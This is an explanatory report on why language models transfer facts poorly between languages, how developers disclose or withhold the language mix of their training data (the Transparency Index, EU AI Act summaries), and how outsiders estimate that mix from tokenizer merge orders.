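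The spelling of names is part of the reason. When the researchers began a model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points for questions in a different script and 0.5 for the rest. That is a small part of a 12-point effect. Some of the remainder may come from the test itself, because a foreign name often has several possible spellings in another script, and the model may not recognise the one the translator chose.

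### Consistent answers without shared storage

Other researchers measure consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answers in two languages, right or wrong. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza introduced a measure called RankC in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). The model ranks a list of possible answers in each language. RankC compares the top answer in both lists, then the top two, the top three and so on, and takes a weighted average of the overlaps. For *N* candidates, the weight of the overlap at rank *j* is:

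*wⱼ* = *e*^(*N*−*j*) / (*e*^(*N*−1) + *e*^(*N*−2) + … + *e*⁰)

A model might rank candidates for the capital of Oyo State as Ibadan, Lagos, Kano in English and as Lagos, Ibadan, Kano in Yorùbá. The top answers differ, but the top two and top three contain the same names. With three candidates, the weights for overlap in the top one, top two and top three are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the consistency is 0.24 + 0.09, or about 0.33. The measure ignores which answer is correct, so a model that put Kano first in both languages could score 1. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) uses the same measure to compare sentences in one language with versions that switch language partway.

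Qi and colleagues found that the models of the time had low consistency across languages, and that larger models were not visibly more consistent. Consistency was higher between languages that shared more vocabulary, and shared vocabulary predicted it better than how closely related the languages were. They suspected that facts spread between languages mainly through shared words, and only a little through any deeper representation common to all languages.

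A model can also give consistent answers across languages because it has learned the same fact separately in each one. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* by adapting methods for editing a single fact inside a model. If changing the fact in one language also changes the answer in another, the two languages probably share the stored fact. They found that languages often gave consistent answers without sharing storage, especially when their scripts differed. They estimate that full sharing could raise accuracy in a model's best language by up to 150% on average, because that language would gain facts the model had stored only in others.

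### An experiment with invented facts

Tests of finished models can't show where the barrier arises, so Gaber and colleagues used their 2,048 invented facts to track transfer between languages in new models, each trained on equal amounts of two languages. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for every combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. Each fact in one group, for example, appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. They also spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so that matching spellings could not link the two languages.

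After training, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages. For accuracy in language A, the researchers fitted:

acc_A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, and α is the accuracy with no exposures. β_A is the accuracy gained from one exposure in language A itself, and β_B is the gain in language A from one exposure in language B. The transfer score is:

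100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means that training on a fact in Arabic improves the model's accuracy in English as much as training on it in English does. In one small English–Arabic model, the fit for English gave a β_A of 0.00049 and a β_B of 0.0000031, so 1,000 English exposures add 49 percentage points to accuracy in English, while 1,000 Arabic ones add 0.3. The Arabic-to-English score is the ratio of β_B to β_A, or 0.6%. Averaging the scores for both directions gives the model's overall score of 0.9%.

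An English–Russian model of the same size (360 million parameters) scored 1.9%. An English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%, so about 17 exposures in one language were needed to match one in the other. These scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the small models may have transferred nothing, and the apparent gain from size could be partly noise. Training on Arabic made the small model slightly better at predicting English text in general, but this benefit did not extend to facts.

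### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in grammar, script, vocabulary and subject matter, and any of these differences could keep facts from transferring. To isolate the effect of separate tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that shared none. They doubled the 65,536-token vocabulary and added 65,536 to each token number in the second copy, so token 500 became token 66,036. The two copies had the same grammar, and their words were split into tokens in the same places.

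Facts still did not transfer. The small model scored −2.6% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored −1.5%, which the researchers treat as no transfer. Scores stayed near zero when the two copies consisted of the same documents, apart from the invented facts. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent transfer, even when the languages are otherwise identical.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. When the researchers forced matching tokens in the two copies to share 20% of these numbers, the score was 8.6%. At 50%, it was 82.7%. When matching tokens instead started with identical numbers that training could change freely, the score was 78.6%, because training made some of the pairs diverge.

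For facts to carry over, the shared tokens must also mean the same thing in both languages. Respelling Arabic in Latin letters gives it English tokens without their English meanings, and this produced a score of −0.3%.

That result may explain why a shared alphabet helps so much in ECLeKTic. German and Indonesian have few related words, but a name like Tobias Meister is spelled the same in both, and so probably has the same tokens. The invented names in the English–Arabic experiment had no such overlap. If this is right, Yorùbá may benefit less from its Latin alphabet than expected. For example, the English spelling Ibadan becomes Ìbàdàn in Yorùbá written with all its diacritics, and a tokenizer will usually split the two spellings differently.

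### Translating word by word

If separate tokens are the problem, replacing each Arabic word with an English one should help. Gaber and colleagues did this with a dictionary and kept the Arabic word order and grammar, so one sentence begins "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The dictionary lacked a few words, which they respelled in Latin letters. A program can reverse the replacement, so users would still read and write ordinary Arabic.

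| Languages and model size | Ordinary text | Word-by-word translation |
|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English–Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| English–Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |

All three gains are larger than chance would explain. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that it paired Arabic words with unrelated English ones, the small English–Arabic model scored only 3.0%.

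The benefit was smaller from English to Arabic, the direction of transfer that matters most to speakers of low-resource languages. The small model scored 7.3% in that direction, compared with 17.9% from Arabic to English. The method also made Arabic texts about 30% longer in tokens. It needs a huge dictionary, for which Gaber and colleagues had a language model translate 11 million distinct Arabic word forms. This would be hard to do well for a language that such models know poorly.

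The size of these scores also depends on the formula. A straight line treats every exposure as equally valuable, although the first few hundred teach a model more than later ones. The researchers tried a curve that allows for this:

acc_A = *a* × log(N_A + *k* N_B + 1) + *b*

Here *k* is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth. The curve fits the data better, but it puts *k* at only 0.15% for ordinary English–Arabic training and 0.49% with word-by-word translation in the small model. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve can't estimate *k* reliably. Word-by-word translation helps under both formulas, but how much an Arabic exposure is worth remains uncertain.

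### Why finished models transfer more

A score near 1% is hard to reconcile with models that carry 60% of the facts they know into another language, although the two figures measure different things. ECLeKTic measures the share of known facts that a model can also give in another language, regardless of how often it read them. Gaber and colleagues measure the value of each exposure. If a foreign exposure is worth 1% of a native one, a fact that appears 100,000 times in English is worth 1,000 exposures in Arabic. This calculation goes far beyond the 1,000 exposures they tested, but it suggests how very common facts could transfer between languages while rare ones do not. It does little to explain results on ECLeKTic, where most of the facts are obscure.

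The training conditions were also unlike those of a commercial model. The larger model had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 140 billion tokens, while leading models train on trillions. The text was split evenly between the two languages, whereas a low-resource language usually makes up far less than 1% of training text. Such an uneven mix could make transfer better or worse, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one. Each result comes from a single training run, and the Arabic text was a machine translation of English web pages.

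Invented facts are probably harder to transfer between languages than real ones. The web has many translated texts and many pages that give a person's or company's name in two scripts, and these could teach a model that both spellings refer to the same thing. No document in the experiment linked the two spellings of Cultramive, the invented bicycle company.

Later training probably helps too. Bandarkar and colleagues observed that their five models reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. A model that translates a Yorùbá question into English before retrieving the answer needs less transfer between its stored facts. Reasoning also helps recall in general. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Most of the facts they missed were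 already stored.

It is unclear how far such training can go. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. One of them, Qwen3-30B, improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic. The researchers see this as a sign that more of this training could recover many facts, but the gain so far is tiny. Better recall also can't supply a fact the model never stored, and storing the same fact separately in several languages uses capacity that could have held other facts.

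### Mixing translated words into English text

Developers could instead try to improve transfer during pretraining. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) at Apple present LINK, a method that replaces randomly chosen words in English training text with translations from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. The researchers don't try to make the grammar correct or even the translations accurate. In one recipe, for example, the cinnamon becomes "der Zimtbaum", the cinnamon tree.

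Each model's training data was 97.5% English and 2.5% another language. For German, French, Chinese and Hindi, the data included only about 340 million tokens, to imitate scarcity. One version of LINK altered 90% of the English documents and replaced up to 70% of the words in each. Another altered only scientific texts, about 4.5% of the English. The table shows average accuracy in each language for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The tests differ between languages, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

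| Language | Without LINK | LINK in most English text | LINK in scientific text |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.5% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| French | 44.5% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Chinese | 47.8% | 49.0% | 48.7% |
| Hindi | 38.4% | 39.6% | 38.2% |
| Swahili | 48.5% | 48.5% | 50.1% |
| Yorùbá | 40.0% | 40.7% | 38.7% |
| Igbo | 61.6% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Amharic | 42.1% | 41.6% | 40.9% |

The gains are modest, and altering most of the English text lowered English scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Altering only scientific text lowered them much less. Results for the four African languages are mixed, perhaps because their dictionaries are small. Wiktionary supplied about 48,000 entries for German but only about 700 for Yorùbá. In Amharic, a model trained on Amharic alone scored highest, at 44.7%.

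Gaber and colleagues tried a similar method, called code-switching, in their English–Arabic models. They varied how many documents and words it affected, but the transfer score never rose above 2.2%. The difference in results may be partly because they kept the invented facts out of the altered documents. LINK can alter the text that states a fact, which partly exposes the model to that fact in the other language. This can't fully explain the difference, because LINK still improved German scores on science questions when Sedova and colleagues altered everything except scientific text.

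The two studies also measure different outcomes. LINK's tests cover school science, common sense and sentence completion, where a model can improve just by learning more German words. Only 2.5% of the training text was German, so adding German words to the English text could help a lot. Gaber and colleagues' models were already trained on as much Arabic as English, and their score is designed to exclude general improvement in a language. The score is also too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

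Code-switching did raise the score between the two copies of English, to 71.8%, but every word there has an exact counterpart, which is rarely true of English and Arabic. Neither study tested whether altering the documents that state particular facts improves recall of those facts in the other language, so it is unknown whether LINK would help a model answer a question like the one about the Nigerian health survey.

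## What developers disclose about the languages in their training data

Gaber and colleagues could work out the effect of an Arabic exposure because they knew how many there were. Researchers who test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have no such numbers. Some developers used to publish them, but most now give no percentages. A new EU law requires developers to describe their training data, but what they have written about languages so far is mostly vague.

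### From word counts to no figures

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with word counts by language, which showed roughly how much of each language was in the training data. In its report on GPT-4 three years later, the company did not disclose how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

Meta also disclosed less over time, but more gradually. Its Llama 2 paper has a table of percentages by language. For Llama 3, Meta gave a single percentage for all multilingual text combined. For Llama 4 it gave no figure, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for that model.

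Outsiders can learn very little about any one language from a single figure for the share of multilingual text. If 10% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is not in English, the other languages together make up a trillion tokens. Yorùbá could account for a billion of those tokens or none of them, so outsiders can't work out from Llama 3's published share how much Yorùbá the model trained on.

The number of supported languages is even less informative. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and raised the number of supported languages from 29 to 119, according to company documents quoted in the *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Alibaba could list Luxembourgish, one of the 119, as supported whether it made up 0.0001% of the tokens (36 million) or 0.1% (36 billion).

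Alibaba's list of supported languages includes Swahili and Afrikaans but not Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo, Amharic or Quechua. What it leaves out is slightly more useful than what it includes, but the omissions don't prove that the corpus lacks those languages, because a web corpus always contains some text in languages Alibaba doesn't list as supported.

Alibaba may never have chosen a share for each language. It describes selecting training text document by document, using labels such as educational value and subject, instead of fixing how much to take from each source. The language mix would then be partly a by-product of other decisions, though Alibaba could still measure each language's share afterwards.

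### The Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, using one flagship model per company. One indicator, "Data language composition", covers the mix of languages in all the text used to build the model. To earn the point, a company must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, give each one's share of documents to two significant figures, and briefly explain how it identified the languages. Documents whose language it couldn't identify can be listed as "Unknown".

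Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the Stanford team prepared the other six (listed in Stanford CRFM, 2025). The table shows the answers for eight of the companies and what each disclosed about the size of its training data.

| Company | Model | Size of training data | Languages in the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 12 trillion tokens | percentages for 12 languages | 1 |
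| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens | a list of 119, without shares | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 trillion tokens | more than English and Chinese | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 22 and 40 trillion tokens (two models) | nothing | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | withheld | withheld | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | withheld | withheld | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | nothing | nothing | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | nothing | nothing | 0 |

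The four companies that gave a size let people download the model, and the other four do not. But of the four with open weights, only IBM gave language figures. The closest thing to a figure in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* is a remark that the company had expanded "multilingual coverage beyond English and Chinese". Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta finished in the bottom half of the Index.

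Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the sources for Llama 4. People write such posts in many languages that have few web pages, so Meta may have considerably more everyday Hausa or Tagalog text than any public crawl contains. Meta hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether it does, or how much of that text it used.

Each report also includes the same invented example of a good answer, with English at 80% and Spanish at 5.0%. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the example appears just below OpenAI's actual answer, "Not disclosed", so a hurried reader could mistake it for OpenAI's data.

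The average total score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. (The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 40.) Part of the fall may be because the Stanford team made several indicators stricter. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

### IBM's figures

IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest total in the Index's three editions. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company gives the following estimates for text other than code.

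| Language | Share of documents | Language | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | Portuguese | 1.3% |
| French | 2.3% | Italian | 0.78% |
| Spanish | 2.1% | Dutch | 0.59% |
| German | 2.0% | Czech | 0.28% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | Korean | 0.20% |
| Chinese | 1.5% | Arabic | 0.19% |

Another 6.9% is "Unknown", about 36 times the Arabic share. English has roughly twice its share in Common Crawl, probably because FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, the two largest public datasets IBM used, are both English collections.

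IBM also describes its filters, and for low-resource languages this is more informative than the percentages. One filter keeps only documents in the twelve languages in the table. IBM chose to leave out Russian, although it is one of the languages with the most text online. If Granite knows less in Russian than in Italian, the main reason can't be that Russian text is scarce. Yorùbá text is scarce, but the filter would have removed it however much there was.

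This kind of evidence could distinguish a shortage of text from a developer's choice, but for most commercial models nobody outside the company has it. Even for Granite it leaves some uncertainty, because some Russian or Yorùbá text probably got past the filter, either mislabelled or among the unknown documents, and the model may have learned facts about Russia or Nigeria from English text.

Even IBM's percentages are shares of documents, not of training tokens. IBM counted the documents before it tokenized the text and before any further sampling. If a corpus had 1,000 English pages of 1,000 tokens each and 10 Yorùbá pages of 300 tokens each, Yorùbá would make up about 1% of the documents but about 0.3% of the tokens.

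| What the developer counts | Yorùbá share |
|---|---|
| Documents | 1.0% |
| Tokens | 0.3% |
| Tokens, if training repeats the Yorùbá pages four times | 1.2% |

The same corpus can so give language shares that differ by a factor of four, and the Index calls for the first kind. Arabic's 0.19% would be about 23 billion of Granite's 12 trillion tokens only if Arabic documents were of average length, the code did not affect the share and IBM did no further sampling.

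The Index's 1% threshold is a bigger limitation. Low-resource languages each make up far less than 1% of a typical web corpus, so a company could score the point without reporting any of them. IBM's list would have stopped at Portuguese if it had reported only what the indicator requires. Even if every company earned a perfect score, the share of Yorùbá, Hausa or Quechua would still be unknown in every model.

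### Competition

Anthropic is one of the few companies that explain why they withhold language figures in particular. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company says that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects its competitive advantage and intellectual property. It adds that it does publish results on multilingual tests such as MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

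Both points have some merit. Finding a good mix of training data takes many experiments, and a rival who knew the mix could skip some of them. IBM estimates that the whole Granite 3.0 family used about nine times as much computation as the final training run of its 8-billion-parameter model. That total includes the other models' final runs, so it doesn't show how much computation the experiments used, but IBM says it also includes tests of data mixtures. And for a Yorùbá speaker choosing a chatbot, a test score in Yorùbá is more useful than the number of Yorùbá tokens in the training data.

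But a score can't show why a model does badly, which is what researchers and people who collect text in small languages need to know. A rival also might not gain much from a short table of rounded percentages, since it wouldn't reveal which pages the company used, how it filtered them, in what order the model trained on them or how often it repeated them. The figures also lose commercial value once a newer model replaces the old one, so a company would lose little by publishing them a year or two late.

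Some companies see openness as an advantage. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for Granite, describes the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". IBM sells mainly to businesses, which often need to know where a model's data came from. The Index found that the four companies that sell only to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on questions about how companies build their models. IBM may also have less to protect, because its models don't compete with the strongest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic.

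### Security and privacy

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google's whole answer on the languages in its training data is "We do not disclose this." It also declines to name its public datasets or the people who write data for it, for security reasons. It argues that detailed reporting on training datasets can help attackers reconstruct private information or poison the data, which means planting text that changes how a model behaves.

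The privacy argument against disclosure applies to the training texts or a list of their sources, but not to the percentage of text in each language, because percentages contain no names or medical histories.

The poisoning argument is slightly stronger, especially for small languages. Someone publishing false pages to make a chatbot repeat a claim in Yorùbá would want to know how much genuine Yorùbá text is in the training data. But an attacker can get a rough idea from Common Crawl, and would learn much more from a list of the sites a company crawls than from a rounded total. Companies could also publish a range instead of an exact figure.

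### Copyright

None of the companies in the table cites copyright suits as a reason for withholding language figures, so the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed the training-data summaries that companies publish under EU law and found that none mentions a data source currently the subject of a lawsuit over AI training (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped.

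A company facing such suits has a reason not to list its sources, since the list could become evidence against it. But disclosing how much of its training data is in each language would rarely help a plaintiff, because those figures don't identify any author, publisher or website.

Very small languages may be an exception. Some have only one or two news publishers online. If a company reported far more text in such a language than the public web contains, those publishers could reasonably suspect that the company had copied their archives or scanned their books. This is a reason to group the smallest languages together or round their figures, but it hardly justifies withholding the shares of larger languages such as Hausa or Korean.

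Contracts with suppliers can also limit what developers disclose. IBM could not reveal what it pays one supplier, Webhose, because their contract forbids it. A contract might also forbid a company from describing a particular dataset, but it would seldom prevent it from giving totals for all its data.

### The cost of documentation

None of the seven companies that leave out language percentages cites workload as the reason, though documentation takes staff time and a company that answers 100 questions from Stanford also has to answer regulators and customers. A developer that already runs language identification should be able to produce a rough table with little work. IBM used the language labels that came with its public datasets and ran free software, CLD2 or a similar program, on the rest.

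Accurate figures for rare languages would cost more because someone who reads each language would have to check a sample. Language-identification software makes mistakes, so the text a company counts as Quechua might be mostly Spanish or junk. The expense is a fair objection to demanding exact figures for 1,000 languages, but checking a few hundred pages in each of the 50 most widely spoken would cost very little compared with training a leading model.

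According to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral states that it provides no information about its training data. The report gives the company no points on any question about the data's languages, size or subject matter. Mistral gave no reason specific to languages.

Of these reasons, only competition clearly applies to publishing the percentage of training data in each large language. Security, copyright and cost are mostly reasons to withhold lists of sources or exact figures for the smallest languages, and rounding the figures would address much of that concern.

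### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training (Article 53(1)(d)). Providers must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, and companies that violate it have risked fines since then.

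The law also limits how much detail a provider must give. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and take account of the need to protect trade secrets. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Supporting research into languages is at most a side benefit, and the template reflects this.

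A provider reports the size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a 10,000-fold range. The provider describes languages in one free-text field, "Description of the linguistic characteristics of the overall training data", which has no list of languages and no space for percentages.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each filled this field with a single sentence. The table summarises what they wrote.

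| Model | Date of summary | Languages named | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | English | "strong" English coverage; "substantial representation" of official EU languages and others |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton, Korean | a deliberately diverse range, European and non-European |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | 2 July 2026 | none | a breadth of languages, including official EU ones, "representative of the internet in general" |

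None of the three gives a percentage. The word "substantial" in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) could mean almost any amount. Maltese, one of the EU's 24 official languages, has only about half a million native speakers, and a collection that is substantial for a language of that size could still be a tiny part of a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens.

Elsewhere in its form, OpenAI says it generates synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, for areas where specialised training data is scarce, and it mentions languages as one such area. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have trained on much more text in some small languages than people have put online, but OpenAI doesn't name the languages or give any amounts. Synthetic text, like machine-translated pages, may add few local facts.

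Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is the only one of the three to name any smaller languages. It contrasts languages with many speakers, such as Spanish, with others that have "comparably lower volumes", such as Basque, Breton and Korean. It is unclear whether "volumes" refers to speakers or text. Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Breton far fewer than a million, so the grouping gives little indication of how much of either language is in the corpus.

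The word "deliberately" suggests that Anthropic went beyond the mix it found on the web. It might have collected more text in smaller languages, or repeated the text it had. Part of the corpus also comes from physical texts that the company acquired, and counts of web pages would not include books. But Anthropic gives no amounts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether these choices made Basque ten times as common as it is online or barely changed its share.

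Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the most specific disclosure, if taken literally. If the training data had the same language mix as the internet, English would make up between two fifths and half of it, and Yorùbá almost none. But Google's sentence is about languages its models are "trained to work with", so it may describe the range of languages and not their proportions. The summary also covers a family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and doesn't show whether the later models were trained on a different mix.

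The law has produced some new information. In the 2025 Index, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disclosed the size of its training data, but in their EU summaries both ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. This is only a lower limit, but it would make a language's percentage share useful, since 0.01% of such a corpus is at least a billion tokens. Both companies gave a definite answer when the form offered fixed choices, but a vague one when it left an empty field. Offering a few ranges for language shares, such as below 0.001% or above 0.1%, might therefore get better answers without forcing developers to publish the exact makeup of their data.

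### Grades and enforcement

The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. By early December 2026, it had found 80 summaries and graded 64, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
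| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades cover the whole summary, including sections on crawlers, licences and illegal content, so they don't measure how well a provider described the languages in its training data.

The wording of Apertus's summary matters much less because the model is fully open. Outsiders can count the languages in its training data, and a researcher who distrusts the provider's language labels can run a different language-identification tool on the same text. For GPT-6 Astra, outsiders have almost no information beyond the sentence on the form.

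The lab's more detailed criticisms, from August 2026, explain the low grades. Most providers name Common Crawl as a source but don't say which releases they used. This matters for languages as well as copyright, because one release may contain pages in a rare language that another lacks. Under the template, providers should also list the most relevant domains they crawled, but the lab found that none had identified specific websites. A list of domains would at least have shown whether a company had collected any Yorùbá newspapers.

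By December the lab had also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but whose summaries it couldn't find. The list is preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist, since the lab complains that providers often put them in obscure places. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic published that model's test results in several low-resource languages. It also includes Tiny Aya Base, from Cohere's family of multilingual models, and several of IBM's newer Granite models, despite IBM's record score in the Index.

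Compliance has improved since enforcement began. By 7 August 2026, the lab had found only 39 summaries, and MiniMax was the only Chinese company with one. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published theirs. The number of models listed as missing a summary also rose, from 20 to 46, partly because companies kept releasing models.

The lab cites Euractiv reporting that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply. The office could press companies to publish missing summaries or add detail to fields they left vague. But the template only requires providers to describe the languages, and they can argue that one general sentence is enough. The office would probably have to change the template to get percentages, and it intends to revise the template over time.

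### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available in the state must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law lists what the summary must cover, such as where the data came from, roughly how many data points it contains, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Languages are not on the list, though a developer could mention them when describing the types of data.

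Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the California law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. Even if California won, developers would not have to disclose how much of their training data is in each language, because the law doesn't require it.

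## How outsiders estimate the language mix of an undisclosed corpus

Companies that withhold their language mix often publish their tokenizer, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate costs. Developers that let people download a model have to include its tokenizer. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) show how to estimate, from a tokenizer alone, the mix of languages in the text used to build it.

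### How the order of merges limits the language mix

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which splits a sample of text into words and the words into bytes. It then counts every pair of neighbouring bytes, joins the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the text, and counts again. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later step may join "th" and "e" into "the". This continues until the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size, often 100,000 tokens or more. A tokenizer applies these merges to new text in the order they were made, so the published file lists them in that order.

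Suppose the sample contains only English and a language B, and three pairs occur this often per thousand:

| Pair | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 2 |
| ka | 5 | 40 |
| er | 18 | 3 |

Let *w* be the English share. If the program merged "th" first, "th" was at least as frequent in the mixture as "ka":

30*w* + 2(1 − *w*) ≥ 5*w* + 40(1 − *w*)

So *w* is at least 38/63, or about 0.60. If the tokenizer merged "ka" next, ahead of "er", then 5*w* + 40(1 − *w*) ≥ 18*w* + 3(1 − *w*), so *w* is at most 0.74. These two merges put the English share between 60% and 74%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives one such inequality for every pair it was chosen over.

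For many languages, let *αᵢ* be the share of language *i*, and let *cᵢ,ₜ*(*p*) be how often pair *p* occurs in a sample of that language just before merge number *t*. If *mₜ* is the pair that the program merged at that step, then for every other pair *p*:

Σᵢ *αᵢ* *cᵢ,ₜ*(*mₜ*) ≥ Σᵢ *αᵢ* *cᵢ,ₜ*(*p*)

Outsiders don't have the original text, so they count pairs in their own samples of each language. These counts are slightly inaccurate, so there may be no set of shares that satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues therefore add two non-negative allowances to the left-hand side, *vₜ* for the merge and *vₚ* for the competing pair, and look for the shares that need the smallest total allowance. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve, although solving it for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

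### Accuracy on known mixtures

A test of the method used 100 tokenizers trained on random mixtures of 112 languages. The typical error was about 0.01 percentage points per language. A simpler approach, counting how many tokens in the vocabulary belong to each language, was off by about 0.6 points, and random guessing was off by 1.2.

That test used samples from the same web corpus as the tokenizers' training text. When the researchers instead used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points, or about 0.9 points for tokenizers that start from characters rather than bytes, as those of Llama, Mistral and Gemma do. Nobody outside a company has a sample of its filtered corpus, so real errors are probably much larger than 0.01 points. An estimate for English would still be useful with an error of one point, but that error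 is a thousand times Quechua's share of Common Crawl.

### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

The table gives their estimates for eight tokenizers, as shares of bytes.

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages | Reused in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | GPT-3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 62.6% | 3.2% | GPT-4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 32.8% | 39.0% | |
| Claude 1 | 38.8% | 57.5% | 3.7% | Claude 2 |
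| Llama | 49.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% | Llama 2 |
| Llama 3, added merges only | 21.3% | 30.2% | 48.5% | |
| Gemma | 45.7% | 25.9% | 28.4% | |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.0% | 18.3% | 46.6% | |

Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5, so the estimate covers only the 27,744 that Meta added.

Some of these results match what the companies had disclosed. For example, OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to be English only. Other results are hard to believe. The method estimates that Georgian and Chinese each make up 0.8% of GPT-4o's tokenizer data, although the web corpus behind the samples has about 90 times as much Chinese as Georgian. It also gives 0.2% to both Icelandic and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers, and 0.0% to Swahili, for which the sample was only one megabyte. Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo and Quechua are not among the 112 languages, so the method gives no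 estimate for them.

### Why a tokenizer's mix can differ from the model's

A developer can build a model's tokenizer from one mix of text and train the model on another. *TokEval* (2026), for example, compares tokenizers by training models on the same text with 46 tokenizer configurations, including those of Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the tokenizers of Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek as trained on those models' pretraining data. But Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained Llama's tokenizer on a different mix from the model. They estimate that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's data and English web pages 11.3%, while Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web text for the model.

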